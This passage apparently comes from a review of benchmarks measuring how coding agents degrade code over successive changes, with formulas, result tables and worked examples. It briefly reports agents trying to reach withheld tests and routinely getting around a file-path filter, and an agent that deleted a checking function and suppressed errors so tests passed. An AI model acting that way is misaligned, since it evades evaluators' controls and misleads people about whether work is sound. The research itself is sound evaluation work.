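Sagenschneider's experiment showed the same pattern, with a stronger effect. Adding a paragraph that asked for well-structured code reduced erosion in the Spring version from 0.087 to 0.048. Giving the agent the exact formula for a structural score to optimise reduced it to 0.008. With the formula, the agent got every current rule right in the last twelve changes, but its code passed the full set of tests so far only 3.3 percent of the time, compared with 26.7 percent without the formula. A plausible explanation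 is that an agent told to improve structure edits more old code and so has more chances to break an old rule. If that is right, the remedy is to let the agent run the earlier tests, which both benchmarks withheld.

### Feedback after every edit

Chapados and colleagues tried reminding agents repeatedly while they worked. Each time an agent changed code, their program measured the changed functions and sent the agent a list of those with a complexity above 6, along with advice on simplifying them. To separate the effect of the measurements from that of the advice, they gave a second group of agents the same advice at the same moments without measurements. A third group got no messages.

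The table shows the effect on erosion in the finished programs.

| Model | Effect of the advice alone | Erosion with advice alone | Further effect of the measurements |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.38 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −0.20 | 0.43 | −0.43 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | −0.18 | 0.53 | −0.53 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −0.13 | 0.70 | −0.69 |

With the measurements, erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint, so there was almost no decline. The advice alone was almost enough for Haiku, while Luna mostly didn't follow it until given a list of specific functions. OpenAI's product team also found that written rules in its documentation were often not enough until a linter enforced them.

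Such a large drop in the score was to be expected, because erosion only counts functions with a complexity above 10, and the agents brought at least 94 percent of the listed functions down to 6. They did this largely by splitting functions. To check how much of the improvement depended on splitting, Chapados and colleagues merged helper functions that the program used only once back into the functions that called them. For DeepSeek, GLM and Luna, only 8 to 18 percent of the improvement remained. In the web shop, this would be like rejoining the three parts of `calculate_total` and getting an erosion of 0.8 again.

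The splitting still had some value. The total amount of branching in these three models' programs also fell, by 14 to 21 percent, so some of the logic became simpler. The team read 20 of the largest improvements by DeepSeek and GLM and judged that 17 had divided the code into meaningful parts that somebody could name and test. The sample was small and the judges had designed the method, but three well-named functions are usually easier to work on than a single function of 100 lines.

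Better structure didn't make the programs more correct. When agents received reports on both complexity and test coverage, their test pass rate was on average 1.7 percentage points lower than with the advice alone, though the margin of error just includes zero. A different statistical analysis of the same runs did find a small drop. Reports on test coverage alone increased erosion for three of the four models, so a team that pushes its agents to test every line should probably watch the code's structure too.

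The experiment also shows how hard it is to keep tests hidden from an agent. Agents working on SlopCodeBench problems tried many times to reach off-limits material, but the operating system's isolation blocked every attempt. Another benchmark relied on a simple file-path filter. Agents routinely got around it, and the team had to discard 36 runs.

### What the scores can miss

Erosion counts all complex functions equally, wherever they are in the program. Some of the rules in Sagenschneider's experiment required complicated but self-contained calculations, such as converting phone numbers to a standard format. A complex function for this does little harm if nobody has to change it again, but the same complexity is much worse in a function that every new rule has to pass through.

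Sagenschneider compared the Spring application with one built on OfficeFloor, a framework in which each rule becomes a separate function. With plain requests, erosion was slightly higher in the OfficeFloor version (0.126 versus 0.087), though the difference could be due to chance. But in the Spring version, 62 percent of the mass in overly complex functions was in the one class that every new rule had to edit, compared with none in the OfficeFloor version. Sagenschneider is affiliated with OfficeFloor, so the choice of comparison deserves some suspicion, but the objection to the erosion score doesn't depend on which framework is better.

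The verbosity score has a similar weakness, because it counts duplicated lines the same whether or not the duplication is useful. Among the human repositories, Hugging Face's popular transformers library scored 0.45, about the same as the average agent, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models so that changing one model can't break another. An agent that copies a delivery rule into three files gets no comparable benefit.

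Good quality scores also don't guarantee that the next change will succeed. In Orlanski's data, erosion at one checkpoint had almost no correlation with passing the next. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) study this question in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* by giving the same agent the same task in cleaner and messier versions of the code.

Most maintenance also starts with a program that people have already organised, whereas SlopCodeBench's agents start with nothing and can follow only their own example. The benchmark therefore probably shows a worse decline than an established project would. When Chapados and colleagues had agents update existing open-source projects to their next release, with only the general advice, average erosion changed by less than 0.001. But most of the code in those projects was not the agents' work, so even bad additions could hardly change the score.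 In Sagenschneider's Spring application, the agent's sixty changes accounted for more than a third of the final complexity, yet erosion was still only 0.087. That is one application and one model, but it suggests that agents do better when they inherit a sound structure, at least while it suits the additions people request.

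## Tests of agents on long project histories

SlopCodeBench's agents extend programs they wrote from scratch, but most maintenance starts from code that other people have written and kept working for years. Three benchmarks test agents on such code. Each starts from a past version of an open-source project, and the agent has to make changes that the project's developers later made. The agent works on its own version of the code throughout.

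Chen and colleagues built the first of these, SWE-CI. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that first appeared as *EvoClaw*. *Beyond Isolated Tasks* (2026), a paper from Fujitsu Research, introduces SWE-STEPS. The benchmarks differ in what they hold constant across agents.

| | SWE-CI | SWE-Milestone | SWE-STEPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every agent | Starting code, target version and its tests | Starting code, tasks, their dependencies and tests | Sequence of pull requests |
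| One step | One to five requirements | One coherent change, 570 lines on average | One pull request |
| Source of the next task | A second agent, which reads the failed tests | A schedule based on dependencies | The project's history |
| Comparison with isolated tasks | No | Yes | Yes |

### SWE-CI: twenty rounds towards a known version

For SWE-CI, Chen and colleagues searched GitHub for Python projects with at least three years of active maintenance, more than 500 stars and a test suite. They then looked for stretches of each project's history in which the dependencies stayed the same, so that one environment could run both the first and the last version. The tasks therefore exclude dependency updates, a common maintenance job. The final 100 tasks come from 68 projects, and the starting and target versions are on average 233 days and 71 commits apart.

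At the start of each round, the system runs the target version's tests on the current code. An "architect" agent reads the failed tests, works out what is missing and writes up to five requirements for what the code should do, without specifying how to implement them. A "programmer" agent then edits the code, and the next round begins. The process ends when all the tests pass or after 20 rounds. Both agents normally run the same model, so a low score can come from badly chosen requirements as well as from bad code.

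In SWE-CI, neither the architect agent nor the programmer agent may run tests. The programmer can read them, but it learns that it has broken something only if the architect asks for a repair in a later round. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, have to get the tests to pass before they merge. SWE-CI therefore probably shows more regressions than the same models would cause in ordinary use.

After each round, the code gets a score called *normalized change*. Let $p$ be the number of tests that the code passes now, $s$ the number that the starting version passed and $t$ the number that the target passes. Then the score $a$ is

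$$a = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p-s}{t-s} & \text{if } p \ge s \\[2ex] \dfrac{p-s}{s} & \text{if } p < s \end{cases}$$

The score is 1 if the code passes as many tests as the target and −1 if every test that passed at the start now fails.

If the starting version passes 80 tests and the target passes 100, code that passes 90 has closed half the gap and scores 10/20 = 0.5. Code that passes only 76 scores −4/80 = −0.05, whereas gaining four tests would have scored 4/20 = 0.2. Chen and colleagues chose the two denominators so that progress and damage both fit on a scale from −1 to 1, but as a result the score penalises damage less than it rewards progress in projects where most tests already pass. The score also depends only on the total number of tests passed, so an agent that fixes 15 tests and breaks five gets the same 0.5 as one that fixes ten and breaks none.

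*EvoScore* combines the scores from all $N$ rounds, $a_1$ to $a_N$, into a weighted average:

$$\text{EvoScore} = \frac{\gamma a_1 + \gamma^2 a_2 + \dots + \gamma^N a_N}{\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^N}$$

With $\gamma = 1$, all rounds count equally. With a larger $\gamma$, later rounds count more. The reasoning is that code that is easy to change pays off later, when new requirements arrive. In this example, one agent starts quickly and then slips back, while the other improves steadily:

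| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | EvoScore, $\gamma = 1$ | EvoScore, $\gamma = 2$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Quick start | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Steady improvement | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

For $\gamma = 2$, the weights are 2, 4 and 8, so the steady agent scores (0.4 + 2.0 + 6.4) / 14 ≈ 0.63.

When Chen and colleagues raised $\gamma$, which gives later rounds more weight, the GPT, DeepSeek and MiniMax models moved up the ranking, the Kimi and GLM models moved down, and Claude's position hardly changed. The researchers suspect that the companies' training methods explain the difference. But a high $\gamma$ rewards any late progress, including that of an agent that simply took longer to understand the project.

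### What SWE-CI found

Chen and colleagues published results for 18 models in March 2026 and later extended the test to 20. Because EvoScore can hide regressions, they also report a *zero-regression rate*, the share of projects in which no change broke a working test. Only two Claude Opus models scored above 0.5 on this measure.

The zero-regression rate depends on how many rounds a model uses as well as on its chance of causing a regression in each round. Stronger models tended to finish early, while weaker ones often used all 20 rounds without finishing. If two models each have a 95 percent chance of getting through a round without a regression, one that finishes in five rounds has a 77 percent chance of causing none, while one that uses all 20 has only a 36 percent chance. A regression counts even if the agent repairs it in the next round.

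By the end, most models had met every requirement in fewer than half of the projects. They made most of their progress in the first four rounds. This is partly because the architect is told to choose the most urgent requirements first and to repair widely used code before individual functions. The tests that still fail in round 15, after fourteen attempts, are probably also harder than those the agents passed in round 1.

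The agents also changed fewer lines than the developers had, and their code scored lower on a maintainability index, a formula based on properties such as size and complexity. Chen and colleagues conclude that the developers' extra lines were an investment in good structure. This may be partly true, but the programmer's instructions were to make only the changes needed for the current requirements, so an agent that restructured the code would have disobeyed them. The developers' 71 commits may also include work that no test checks, which the agents had no reason to do.

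### SWE-Milestone: turning a commit log into a graph

Individual commits make awkward tasks, because one may correct a spelling mistake and the next may redesign a component. Their order can also be misleading, since neighbouring commits may be unrelated. Deng and colleagues therefore group commits into *milestones*, each with a coherent purpose, and work out which milestones depend on which.

The program DeepCommit first discards commits that don't touch the project's source code, such as changes to documentation. It then records which commits edited lines that earlier commits had added. A language model agent uses this record and the commit messages to pick out "seed" commits that started something new. Other agents gather the related commits around each seed, and a coordinating agent assigns every commit to exactly one milestone.

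Next, DeepCommit graphs the dependencies between milestones. A milestone depends on another if its commits edit lines from the other or call functions that the other introduced. Arrows run from each milestone to those that depend on it, and the graph has no loops. Finally, DeepCommit rebuilds the project in the order of the graph and runs its tests. If a commit no longer applies, the graph is usually missing an arrow, and an agent adds it.

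The benchmark contains 98 graded milestones from seven projects in five programming languages. The projects include scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and Dubbo, a Java framework for communication between programs. In one milestone from go-zero, a framework for web services, the agent has to upgrade the project's database library from version 8 to version 9. Version 9 replaced the functions that run before and after each database command, so the agent has to rewrite the code that measures slow commands.

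A milestone becomes available once the agent has submitted all the milestones it depends on, whether or not that work was correct. The agent works through a project in one long session and may run the existing tests or write its own, but it can't see the tests that decide its score. It can't resubmit a milestone, although it can still repair the code while working on a later one.

The method leaves out much routine maintenance. In scikit-learn's history, DeepCommit dropped 39 percent of the small, independent bug fixes and 73 percent of the commits that modernised the build system, because few other commits depended on them. An agent maintaining a whole project would have more tasks that depend little or not at all on its earlier work, so its errors might spread less. *ChainSWE* (2026) comes closer to that kind of work, with sequences of bug fixes from 54 repositories in their original order.

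### New features and old ones

A maintenance agent can fail to add what somebody asked for, and it can break what already worked. Deng and colleagues measure the two separately. For each milestone $m$,

$$\text{Recall}_m = \frac{\text{fixed}_m}{\text{required}_m} \qquad\quad \text{Precision}_m = \frac{\text{fixed}_m + 1}{\text{fixed}_m + \text{broken}_m + 1}$$

Here "required" is the number of tests that failed before the developers' change and passed after it, "fixed" is how many of those pass after the agent's change, and "broken" is the number of older tests that should still pass but don't. The 1 prevents a division by zero when the agent neither fixes nor breaks anything. The milestone's score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low:

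$$\text{Score}_m = \frac{2 \cdot \text{Precision}_m \cdot \text{Recall}_m}{\text{Precision}_m + \text{Recall}_m}$$

The average milestone has about 17 tests for new behaviour and 6,218 for old behaviour. An agent that passes all 17 new tests but breaks 50 old ones, fewer than 1 percent, has a recall of 1 and a precision of 18/68 ≈ 0.26, which gives a score of 0.42. That low score may well be fair, since 50 broken tests could mean that customers can't pay, but it doesn't measure how much of the program works.

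Frontier models scored above 80 percent when they did each milestone in isolation, starting from the developers' code, but none of the 12 models scored above 38.03 percent in continuous runs. The table shows some of the continuous results from Deng and colleagues (2026). A milestone counts as resolved only if all of its new and old tests pass.

| Model | Agent program | Score | Recall | Precision | Resolved |
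|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenHands | 38.0% | 55.2% | 37.3% | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 36.3% | 56.3% | 37.8% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 29.6% | 47.6% | 29.6% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Codex | 28.9% | 49.7% | 27.8% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini CLI | 24.3% | 32.7% | 25.5% | 13.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | OpenHands | 20.2% | 31.4% | 26.3% | 8.5% |

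The gap was largest in scikit-learn, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2 percent on isolated milestones and 21.1 percent in the continuous run. In Element's web messaging client, the inexpensive Gemini 3 Flash did better on isolated milestones than Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 did in continuous runs.

Deng and colleagues conclude that agents can still build new features but can't keep the old ones working. As a run went on, the strongest models kept passing new tests at a nearly steady rate, while their precision got worse. The figures support the claim about old features better than the claim about new ones. Frontier models that started from the developers' code reached an average score of 80 percent, which requires an average recall of at least 67 percent even with perfect precision. The best recall in the continuous runs was 56 percent, so the agents in those runs also built fewer of the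 new features.

Some damage doesn't show up in either measure. One task in nushell, a command-line shell, was to report an error when a program uses `break` outside a loop. The developers added a check at the point where nushell translates `break`. The agent instead deleted the function that checks whether code is inside a loop, and suppressed the error in whole blocks of code. The tests passed only because another part of nushell happened to catch the misplaced `break`. Anyone who needs the deleted function later will have to write it again.

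Among models run in the same agent program, those that read and searched more of the code tended to score higher. The worst results came from agents that kept editing the same files without running tests. This doesn't prove that more testing would have helped them, since an agent that is already stuck will also edit the same file repeatedly. GPT-5.2-Codex rarely ran tests and Gemini 3.1 Pro ran them excessively, and neither did well.

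### How one failure spreads along the graph

Suppose the web shop's history has four milestones. The first adds prices in several currencies. Discount vouchers depend on the currencies, and invoices depend on the vouchers. The remaining milestone, a better product search, doesn't depend on the other three.

If the agent rounds converted prices incorrectly, some currency tests fail. The schedule makes the vouchers available anyway, and the agent builds them on the wrong prices, so voucher tests also fail. Deng and colleagues call these voucher failures *inherited*. If the invoices need a function that the agent never wrote, the program may not start. The invoice tests then can't run, and the researchers count them as *missing*. An unrelated edit may also break the search, which they call an *induced* failure. If the agent corrects the rounding while working on the invoices, they call the affected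 tests *healed*.

Researchers traced every test that went from passing to failing in the runs of Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared the agent's changes with the developers' and classified the original mistakes. Faulty logic accounted for about 57 percent of all events, ahead of missing components and unnecessary edits. Inherited failures caused by faulty logic made up 12 percent of events, and tests that couldn't run because of it made up 17 percent.

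These percentages count events, so one mistake that affects 30 tests over six milestones weighs far more than one that affects a single test once. Inherited failures and missing tests made up a growing share of events as the projects went on. Some of that growth is unavoidable, because later milestones have more predecessors to inherit failures from, but it also shows that the agents weren't repairing failures as fast as they accumulated.

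### SWE-STEPS: the same pull requests, alone and in sequence

The tasks in SWE-STEPS are pull requests, and *Beyond Isolated Tasks* reports that 48.7 percent of them are causally linked to others. Agents work either in a conversational setting, where they get one request after another, or in a setting where they get a single document at the start that describes everything the project needs.

Continuous maintenance is closer to the conversational setting, because nobody has a list of next year's requests. An agent would have a good reason to define the shop's 50-euro free-delivery threshold in one place if it knew from the start that the threshold would later differ by country, but it sees only today's request.

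Tests on isolated pull requests overstated the agents' success by up to 20 percentage points compared with these two settings, though the typical difference may be much smaller. *Beyond Isolated Tasks*, published in April 2026, attributes the gap to "spillover" from earlier code that was faulty or inefficient. The SWE-STEPS gap is not directly comparable with the gap of more than 40 points on SWE-Milestone. The two benchmarks use different scores, and a SWE-Milestone task changes 27 files on average, which gives the agent many chances to break something.

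The Fujitsu researchers also measured the repository's health with two metrics from static analysis, which examines code without running it. *Cognitive complexity* estimates how hard code is to follow. It increases with each branch or loop, and by more when they are nested, so an `if` inside a loop inside another `if` scores higher than the same three in sequence. The other metric, *technical debt*, is usually expressed as the time needed to fix the problems the analysis finds.

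Even when agents completed their tasks, their code was worse on both measures than the developers' code. The sequences come from changes that developers had made to the same projects, so this comparison is closer than the one Orlanski's team could make between small programs and unrelated repositories. But it doesn't show that the extra complexity caused any later task to fail.

### Results for newer models

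The newest models in SWE-Milestone's published results, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, date from early 2026. Models have improved quickly since then, so the scores of 38 percent and below are a poor guide to how GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would perform. Snorkel AI lists results for Astra on programs that agents write from scratch, and Astra's success rate there falls by about half when tests from earlier checkpoints also count. This suggests that the problem persists, but it is little help in estimating how large the gap would be in an established project.

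*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents FeatureLoop, a benchmark of 61 tasks from 34 repositories. In each task, an agent develops software in several stages and receives feedback that adds requirements, clarifies them, or reports which ones it has failed to meet. The checks cover earlier features as well as new ones. In results published in October 2026, the best of 12 frontier models completed 72.1 percent of the tasks.

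That is much higher than any continuous score in SWE-Milestone. Likely reasons include the feedback, newer models and different tasks. A team whose continuous integration reports failures to the agent gives it similar feedback. But across all the models, only 15.4 percent of failed stages recovered within two attempts at correction. If the same holds in ordinary maintenance, a team can't assume that an agent will fix a regression just because a test has reported it.

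*Multi-step SWE*, published in November 2026, tests agents on a series of large requests. The agents start each request from the code they produced for the previous one, and each step has a time limit.

### What the gap between isolated and continuous scores leaves open

Only part of the drop from 80 to 38 percent comes from the harm that agents' earlier code does to their later work.

Later tasks may simply be harder. In SWE-CI, the easier requirements tend to come first, so progress would slow down even if the agent's code were excellent. SWE-CI has no runs that start a late round from the developers' code, so it can't separate task difficulty from the effects of the agent's earlier code. SWE-Milestone can largely rule out task difficulty, because models continued to do well on the later milestones when given them in isolation.

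Repeated counting is a bigger problem for SWE-Milestone. If an agent breaks an old test and never repairs it, the test counts as broken again in every later milestone that includes it. Dubbo has 12 graded milestones, each with about one test for new behaviour and 6,924 for old behaviour. Suppose an agent does every task perfectly except that it breaks ten old tests in the second milestone and leaves them broken. From then on, each milestone has a recall of 1 and a precision of 2/12, which gives a score of 0.29. The average for the project is

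$$\frac{1 + 11 \times 0.286}{12} \approx 0.35$$

One mistake, affecting 0.14 percent of the old tests, has lowered the score from 100 to 35 percent. The agent would also resolve only the first of the twelve milestones, even though the later tasks were no harder. Deng and colleagues also found that the resolved milestones were mostly early ones, but they saw this as a sign that accumulated errors hinder later tasks.

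Repeated counting can't fully explain the decline in precision. If the same ten tests stayed broken, precision would be low but level. In the real runs it kept getting worse, so the agents were probably breaking more tests as they went. Counting a lasting failure again is reasonable when measuring how well the program works on an average day. It is misleading only as a measure of how much harder the next change has become.

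The isolated and continuous runs differ in memory as well as code. In a continuous run, the agent remembers its earlier work, or a summary of it once the session becomes too long. This seemed to help at first. Around the early middle of a project, the agents needed about a sixth fewer steps than for the same milestones in isolation, but later they needed more. The extra steps may have come from bad code or from a summary that left out something important.

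The task descriptions may also favour the isolated runs. While preparing the descriptions, Deng and colleagues had a strong agent attempt each milestone from the developers' code, looked at the tests it failed, and added details the agent couldn't have guessed. After several rounds, the best models typically scored 80 to 90 percent, so the high isolated score is partly a result of how the team wrote the tasks. The team also checked the descriptions in continuous runs, but a description can still rely on something that is obvious in the developers' code and absent from the agent's.

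To find out whether earlier agent code makes the next change harder, researchers have to give the same agent, with the same memory, the same task on two versions of the codebase, one with the earlier agent code and one without it. They also have to separate the tests that were already failing from those the agent breaks. Pan and colleagues do both with their paired tasks.

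## Does agent-written code make the next change harder?

Two experiments from 2026 gave agents the same tasks on two versions of a codebase, one with only developers' code and one that included earlier agent code. In both, agents' success rate was five to six percentage points lower on the version with agent code. One experiment found this drop with agent code that had passed its tests, while the other found it almost entirely with agent code that had already failed some. The difference matters because a team can refuse to merge code that fails its tests, but it can't easily protect itself against code that passes them and makes later changes harder.

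### Turning one benchmark task into two steps

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeThread, a method that splits an ordinary benchmark task into a sequence of two tasks. Each task in a benchmark such as SWE-bench includes a version of a project with a known bug or missing feature, a description of the problem, the developers' fix, and tests for both the new and the existing behaviour.

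The web shop's delivery bug can show how CodeThread works. The shop's original function charges for delivery unless the order is worth more than 50 euros. CodeThread deletes the function's body and keeps only its name and parameters. A language model then describes what the function did, including its inputs, outputs, errors and edge cases, and an agent rewrites the function from that description. The result is two versions of the shop, one with the developers' function and one with the agent's.

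Next, an agent gets the original bug report, which says that an order of exactly 50 euros should ship free, and has to fix the bug in each version separately. The request, the model and the tests are the same both times, so any difference in success beyond chance must come from who wrote the function.

For a fair comparison, the agent's function has to behave like the original, including the bug. Patel and colleagues therefore keep a rewritten function only if it passes every test the original passes and fails every test the developers' fix was meant to satisfy. If an agent happens to write "greater than or equal to 50" in the first step, it has already fixed the bug, so they drop that task.

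This is a sensible control, but it also removes cases in which the agent's code was better than the developers'. Patel and colleagues write that a large majority of tasks survive the filter, but by their counts only a little over half did, 704 of 1,377 for GLM 4.7 and 754 for MiniMax M2.5. They don't report how many tasks dropped out because the agent had already solved the follow-on problem and how many because it had broken something. If accidental fixes were common, agents' code causes less trouble in practice than the experiment suggests.

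### Smaller gaps for some models than for others

The tasks came from four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual consist of bug fixes, FeatBench consists of new features, and SWE-bench Pro mixes both with refactoring. All four models passed the filter on 406 tasks. The table shows the percentage-point change in each model's resolve rate on the follow-on task when it started from its own code instead of the developers'. A task counts as resolved only if the tests for both new and existing behaviour pass.

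| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |
| All four | 406 | −6.2 | 0.0 | −9.6 | −6.2 |

GLM's 13.1-point drop on SWE-bench Pro, measured on 259 tasks, is the largest in the table. The FeatBench figures mean very little because the benchmark has only 16 tasks, of which Claude gained one and GPT-5 lost two. Across all 406 tasks, GPT-5 solved 187 from each starting point.

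Patel and colleagues ran each model only once per task and version, and an agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next with the same code. Their full data include all 2,560 runs that passed a model's own filter. Agents resolved 1,362 of these when starting from the developers' code and 1,231 when starting from agent code, a difference of 5.1 percentage points. In 292 cases they succeeded only from the developers' code, and in 162 only from agent code. These two counts should be about equal if authorship made no difference, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though it probably explains many of the individual failures.

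The drop also varied with the kind of task. Averaged over the models, it was 4.1 points for bug fixes, 6.3 for new features and 8.2 for refactoring.

### Differences that the tests missed

To find out what went wrong, Patel and colleagues compared the cases that agents solved only when starting from the developers' code with those they solved only when starting from agent code, using the 405 cases with complete data. For each case they measured how complex and how long the code was, which files and functions the agents edited, and how difficult the task was for other models. They also had a language model judge whether the agent's first step had changed how the function checks its input or handles errors.

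When the agent had changed input checks or error handling in the first step, the odds that the success came only from the developers' code were 1.83 times as high (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92). The complexity and length of the agent's first-step code, relative to the developers', did not predict this outcome.

Suppose the shop's original function returns an error when an order has no country, while the agent's version silently uses the shop's home country to calculate the delivery fee. Every existing test uses a complete address, so both versions pass. The agent is next asked to make the checkout prompt customers for a missing country. It adds a message that appears whenever the fee function returns an error. This works with the original function, but the agent's version never returns an error, so the customer never sees the message.

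Patel and colleagues found a similar case in a C program that manages a cluster of servers. The developers' function returns zero when it fails to move a slot, which lets the rest of the program react. The agent's version checked the error message for certain keywords and, if it found them, printed the error and continued. The follow-on change kept this behaviour and failed its test.

Two other measurements predicted which version succeeded. Cases solved only from the developers' code tended to be easier tasks, and the agent's follow-on edit tended to be longer when it started from agent code. A longer edit may be a symptom of difficulty, because a struggling agent often writes more.

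The labels seem reliable. One of the researchers' checks confirmed the judge's classification in 48 of 50 cases, and a second judge model gave similar results. But all the measurements together explained little about which version succeeded. The judge also examined 262 cases where the agent had failed only when starting from agent code and its first step differed in more than style. The difference remained after the follow-on change in 86 percent of them, but the judge could connect the failed test to it in only 54 cases, or 21 percent. Those 54 cases are about 2 percent of all 2,560 runs, so they account for about two points of the five-point gap, and the rest is not yet explained.

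### Three tasks with two histories

Pan and colleagues' benchmark, SWE-Maintain, uses real developer changes in their original order, rather than having agents rewrite existing functions. It has 100 episodes of three tasks each, from 50 Python projects. The tasks are small, with a median developer change of 17 lines in one file and a median instruction of 24 words. Of the 200 tasks that come second or third in an episode, 145 extend, modify or depend on something from earlier in that episode.

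Before using an episode, the researchers applied the developers' three changes in order and checked that the tests for earlier tasks kept passing. (In six episodes, the last change deliberately replaced earlier behaviour, so they retired the tests for that behaviour.) So if an earlier test fails during an agent's run, the conflict was not already in the project's history.

Each later task then starts from two places. In what Pan and colleagues call Developer-History, the code contains the developers' solutions to the earlier tasks. In Agent-History, it contains whatever the agent itself produced for them. For each pair, let $Y$ be 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. The cost of building on its own work is the average difference over all $n$ pairs:

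$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i^{\text{agent history}} - Y_i^{\text{developer history}}\right)$$

Five agent programs, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each ran with GPT-5.6 Luna and with DeepSeek V4 Flash, which gave 1,996 pairs. Both runs start the first task of each episode from identical code, so any difference on that task is due to chance. The Agent-History runs did 1.8 points better on it, so they did not start with a chance disadvantage.

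On the later tasks, agents' solve rate was 5.6 points lower (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2) when they built on their own earlier changes, counting only the tests for the new task. The rate was lower in all ten combinations of program and model. The average gap was 4.0 points on the second task and 7.2 on the third.

If the tests of all earlier tasks must pass too, the resolve rate falls from 33.6 percent on the developers' history to 19.6 percent on the agents' own. By this stricter standard, agents succeeded only from the developers' history in 346 pairs and only from their own in 66, so

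$$\Delta = \frac{66 - 346}{1996} \approx -0.14$$

or 14.0 points.

To find out whether this effect came from code debt or from inherited test failures, Pan and colleagues divided the pairs by how the agent's own starting code did on the earlier tests. If agents' code were hard to work with, performance on the next task should drop even when that code passed all of those tests.

| Agent's own starting code | Pairs | Resolved from developers' history | Resolved from own history | Difference | Difference, new task only |
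|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Already fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 | −7.6 |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 | −1.4 |
| Passes them, and hasn't already solved the new task | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 | −1.1 |

In 68 percent of the pairs, the agent's starting code already failed an earlier test, and these pairs account for nearly all of the drop in success. Even when only the new task is counted, they account for about nine tenths of the lost successes. Where the earlier tests passed, agents did slightly better starting from their own earlier code than from the developers', by 2.7 points (95% interval −0.5 to +6.1). Pan and colleagues conclude that the debt agents leave behind consists mainly of test failures, not code that is harder to maintain.

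They add that their data rule out a disadvantage of more than half a point. This is true under the stricter standard, which also requires the earlier tests to pass. On the new task alone, the difference was −1.1 points with an interval from −3.8 to +1.6, which is consistent with a disadvantage of almost four points. The two results differ because agents that started from the developers' code more often solved the new task while breaking an earlier one.

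### One line of code, copied

In the python_unidiff case, an agent reused its own faulty way of splitting text, which is typical of the losses in the data. The library reads each diff as if from an open file, where every line ends with a newline character, so the lines `a` and `b` arrive as `"a\n"` and `"b\n"`. Python's `splitlines()` removes that character and returns `"a"` and `"b"`, while `StringIO` keeps it.

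| | Developer-History | Agent-History |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1: read a list from a string | Developers wrote `StringIO(data)`, tests pass | Agent wrote `diff.splitlines()`, tests fail |
| Task 2: accept strings in the constructor | Agent wrote `StringIO(f)`, tests pass | Agent wrote `f.splitlines()`, tests fail |

Claude Code with DeepSeek V4 Flash did the second task in both columns. The pair counts as −1 and belongs to the group whose starting code already failed an earlier test.

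The agent's first version was not hard to read or change. One expression was wrong, and replacing it in both places would have fixed everything. In each column, the agent copied the code it found. The developers' version therefore gave it an advantage that has little to do with maintainability, because that code contained a correct solution to almost the same problem.

### What counts as an inherited failure

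In SWE-Maintain, the term covers much more than code that an agent broke and left broken, because every change the agent makes goes into the next task's starting code, whether or not it fulfilled the request. The experiment works like a team that merges everything without tests or review.

On average, agents solved only about 43 percent of the first tasks, so about 57 percent of second tasks began with a failure inherited from the first. By the third task, after two chances to fail, the share was about 78 percent. The overall figure of 68 percent reflects how often agents fail a task at least as much as how they treat existing code.

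In 28 percent of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task. If that was the first task, the second began with no agent-written code in the codebase. Any difficulty on the new task came from the missing earlier change rather than from bad code.

In another 26 percent, the failures involved missing names or functions with the wrong parameters. Some of these features may work correctly but use different names or parameters from those the developers' tests expect, which is still a problem if other programs rely on the expected names.

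The clearest evidence that faulty code does harm comes from the 38 percent of cases where the earlier tests failed only because the program gave a wrong result. In those cases, agents solved 4.4 percentage points fewer of the new tasks than when they started from the developers' history (95% interval 1.0 to 7.7).

Only 1.9 percent of tasks with inherited failures ended with all tests passing, but this figure is also easy to misread as a measure of how well agents repair code. The agents weren't asked to repair anything, didn't know that anything was wrong, and couldn't run the tests that would have revealed the failures. To succeed, an agent would often have had to complete an earlier request that nobody had mentioned to it. FeatureLoop is a fairer measure because its agents received reports of what had failed, although the recovery rate there was low too.

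So the 14.0-point loss is best read as the effect of merging every change. Running tests before each merge would keep out some of these changes but not all, because tests for a new feature often don't exist until somebody writes the feature.

Results from *ChainSWE* also suggest that unfinished work is the main problem. It reports the same bug fixes from two starting points, one with the developers' earlier fixes in place and one with the agent's own. This separates a task's difficulty from the state of the code, which Pan and colleagues write that benchmarks such as *ChainSWE* can't do. Across seven models, agents fixed an average of 58.9 percent of bugs after the developers' fixes and 36.5 percent after their own. GPT-5.5 did about equally well on the first bug either way. On the third, it succeeded 75.9 percent of the time after the developers' fixes and 28.2 percent after its own.

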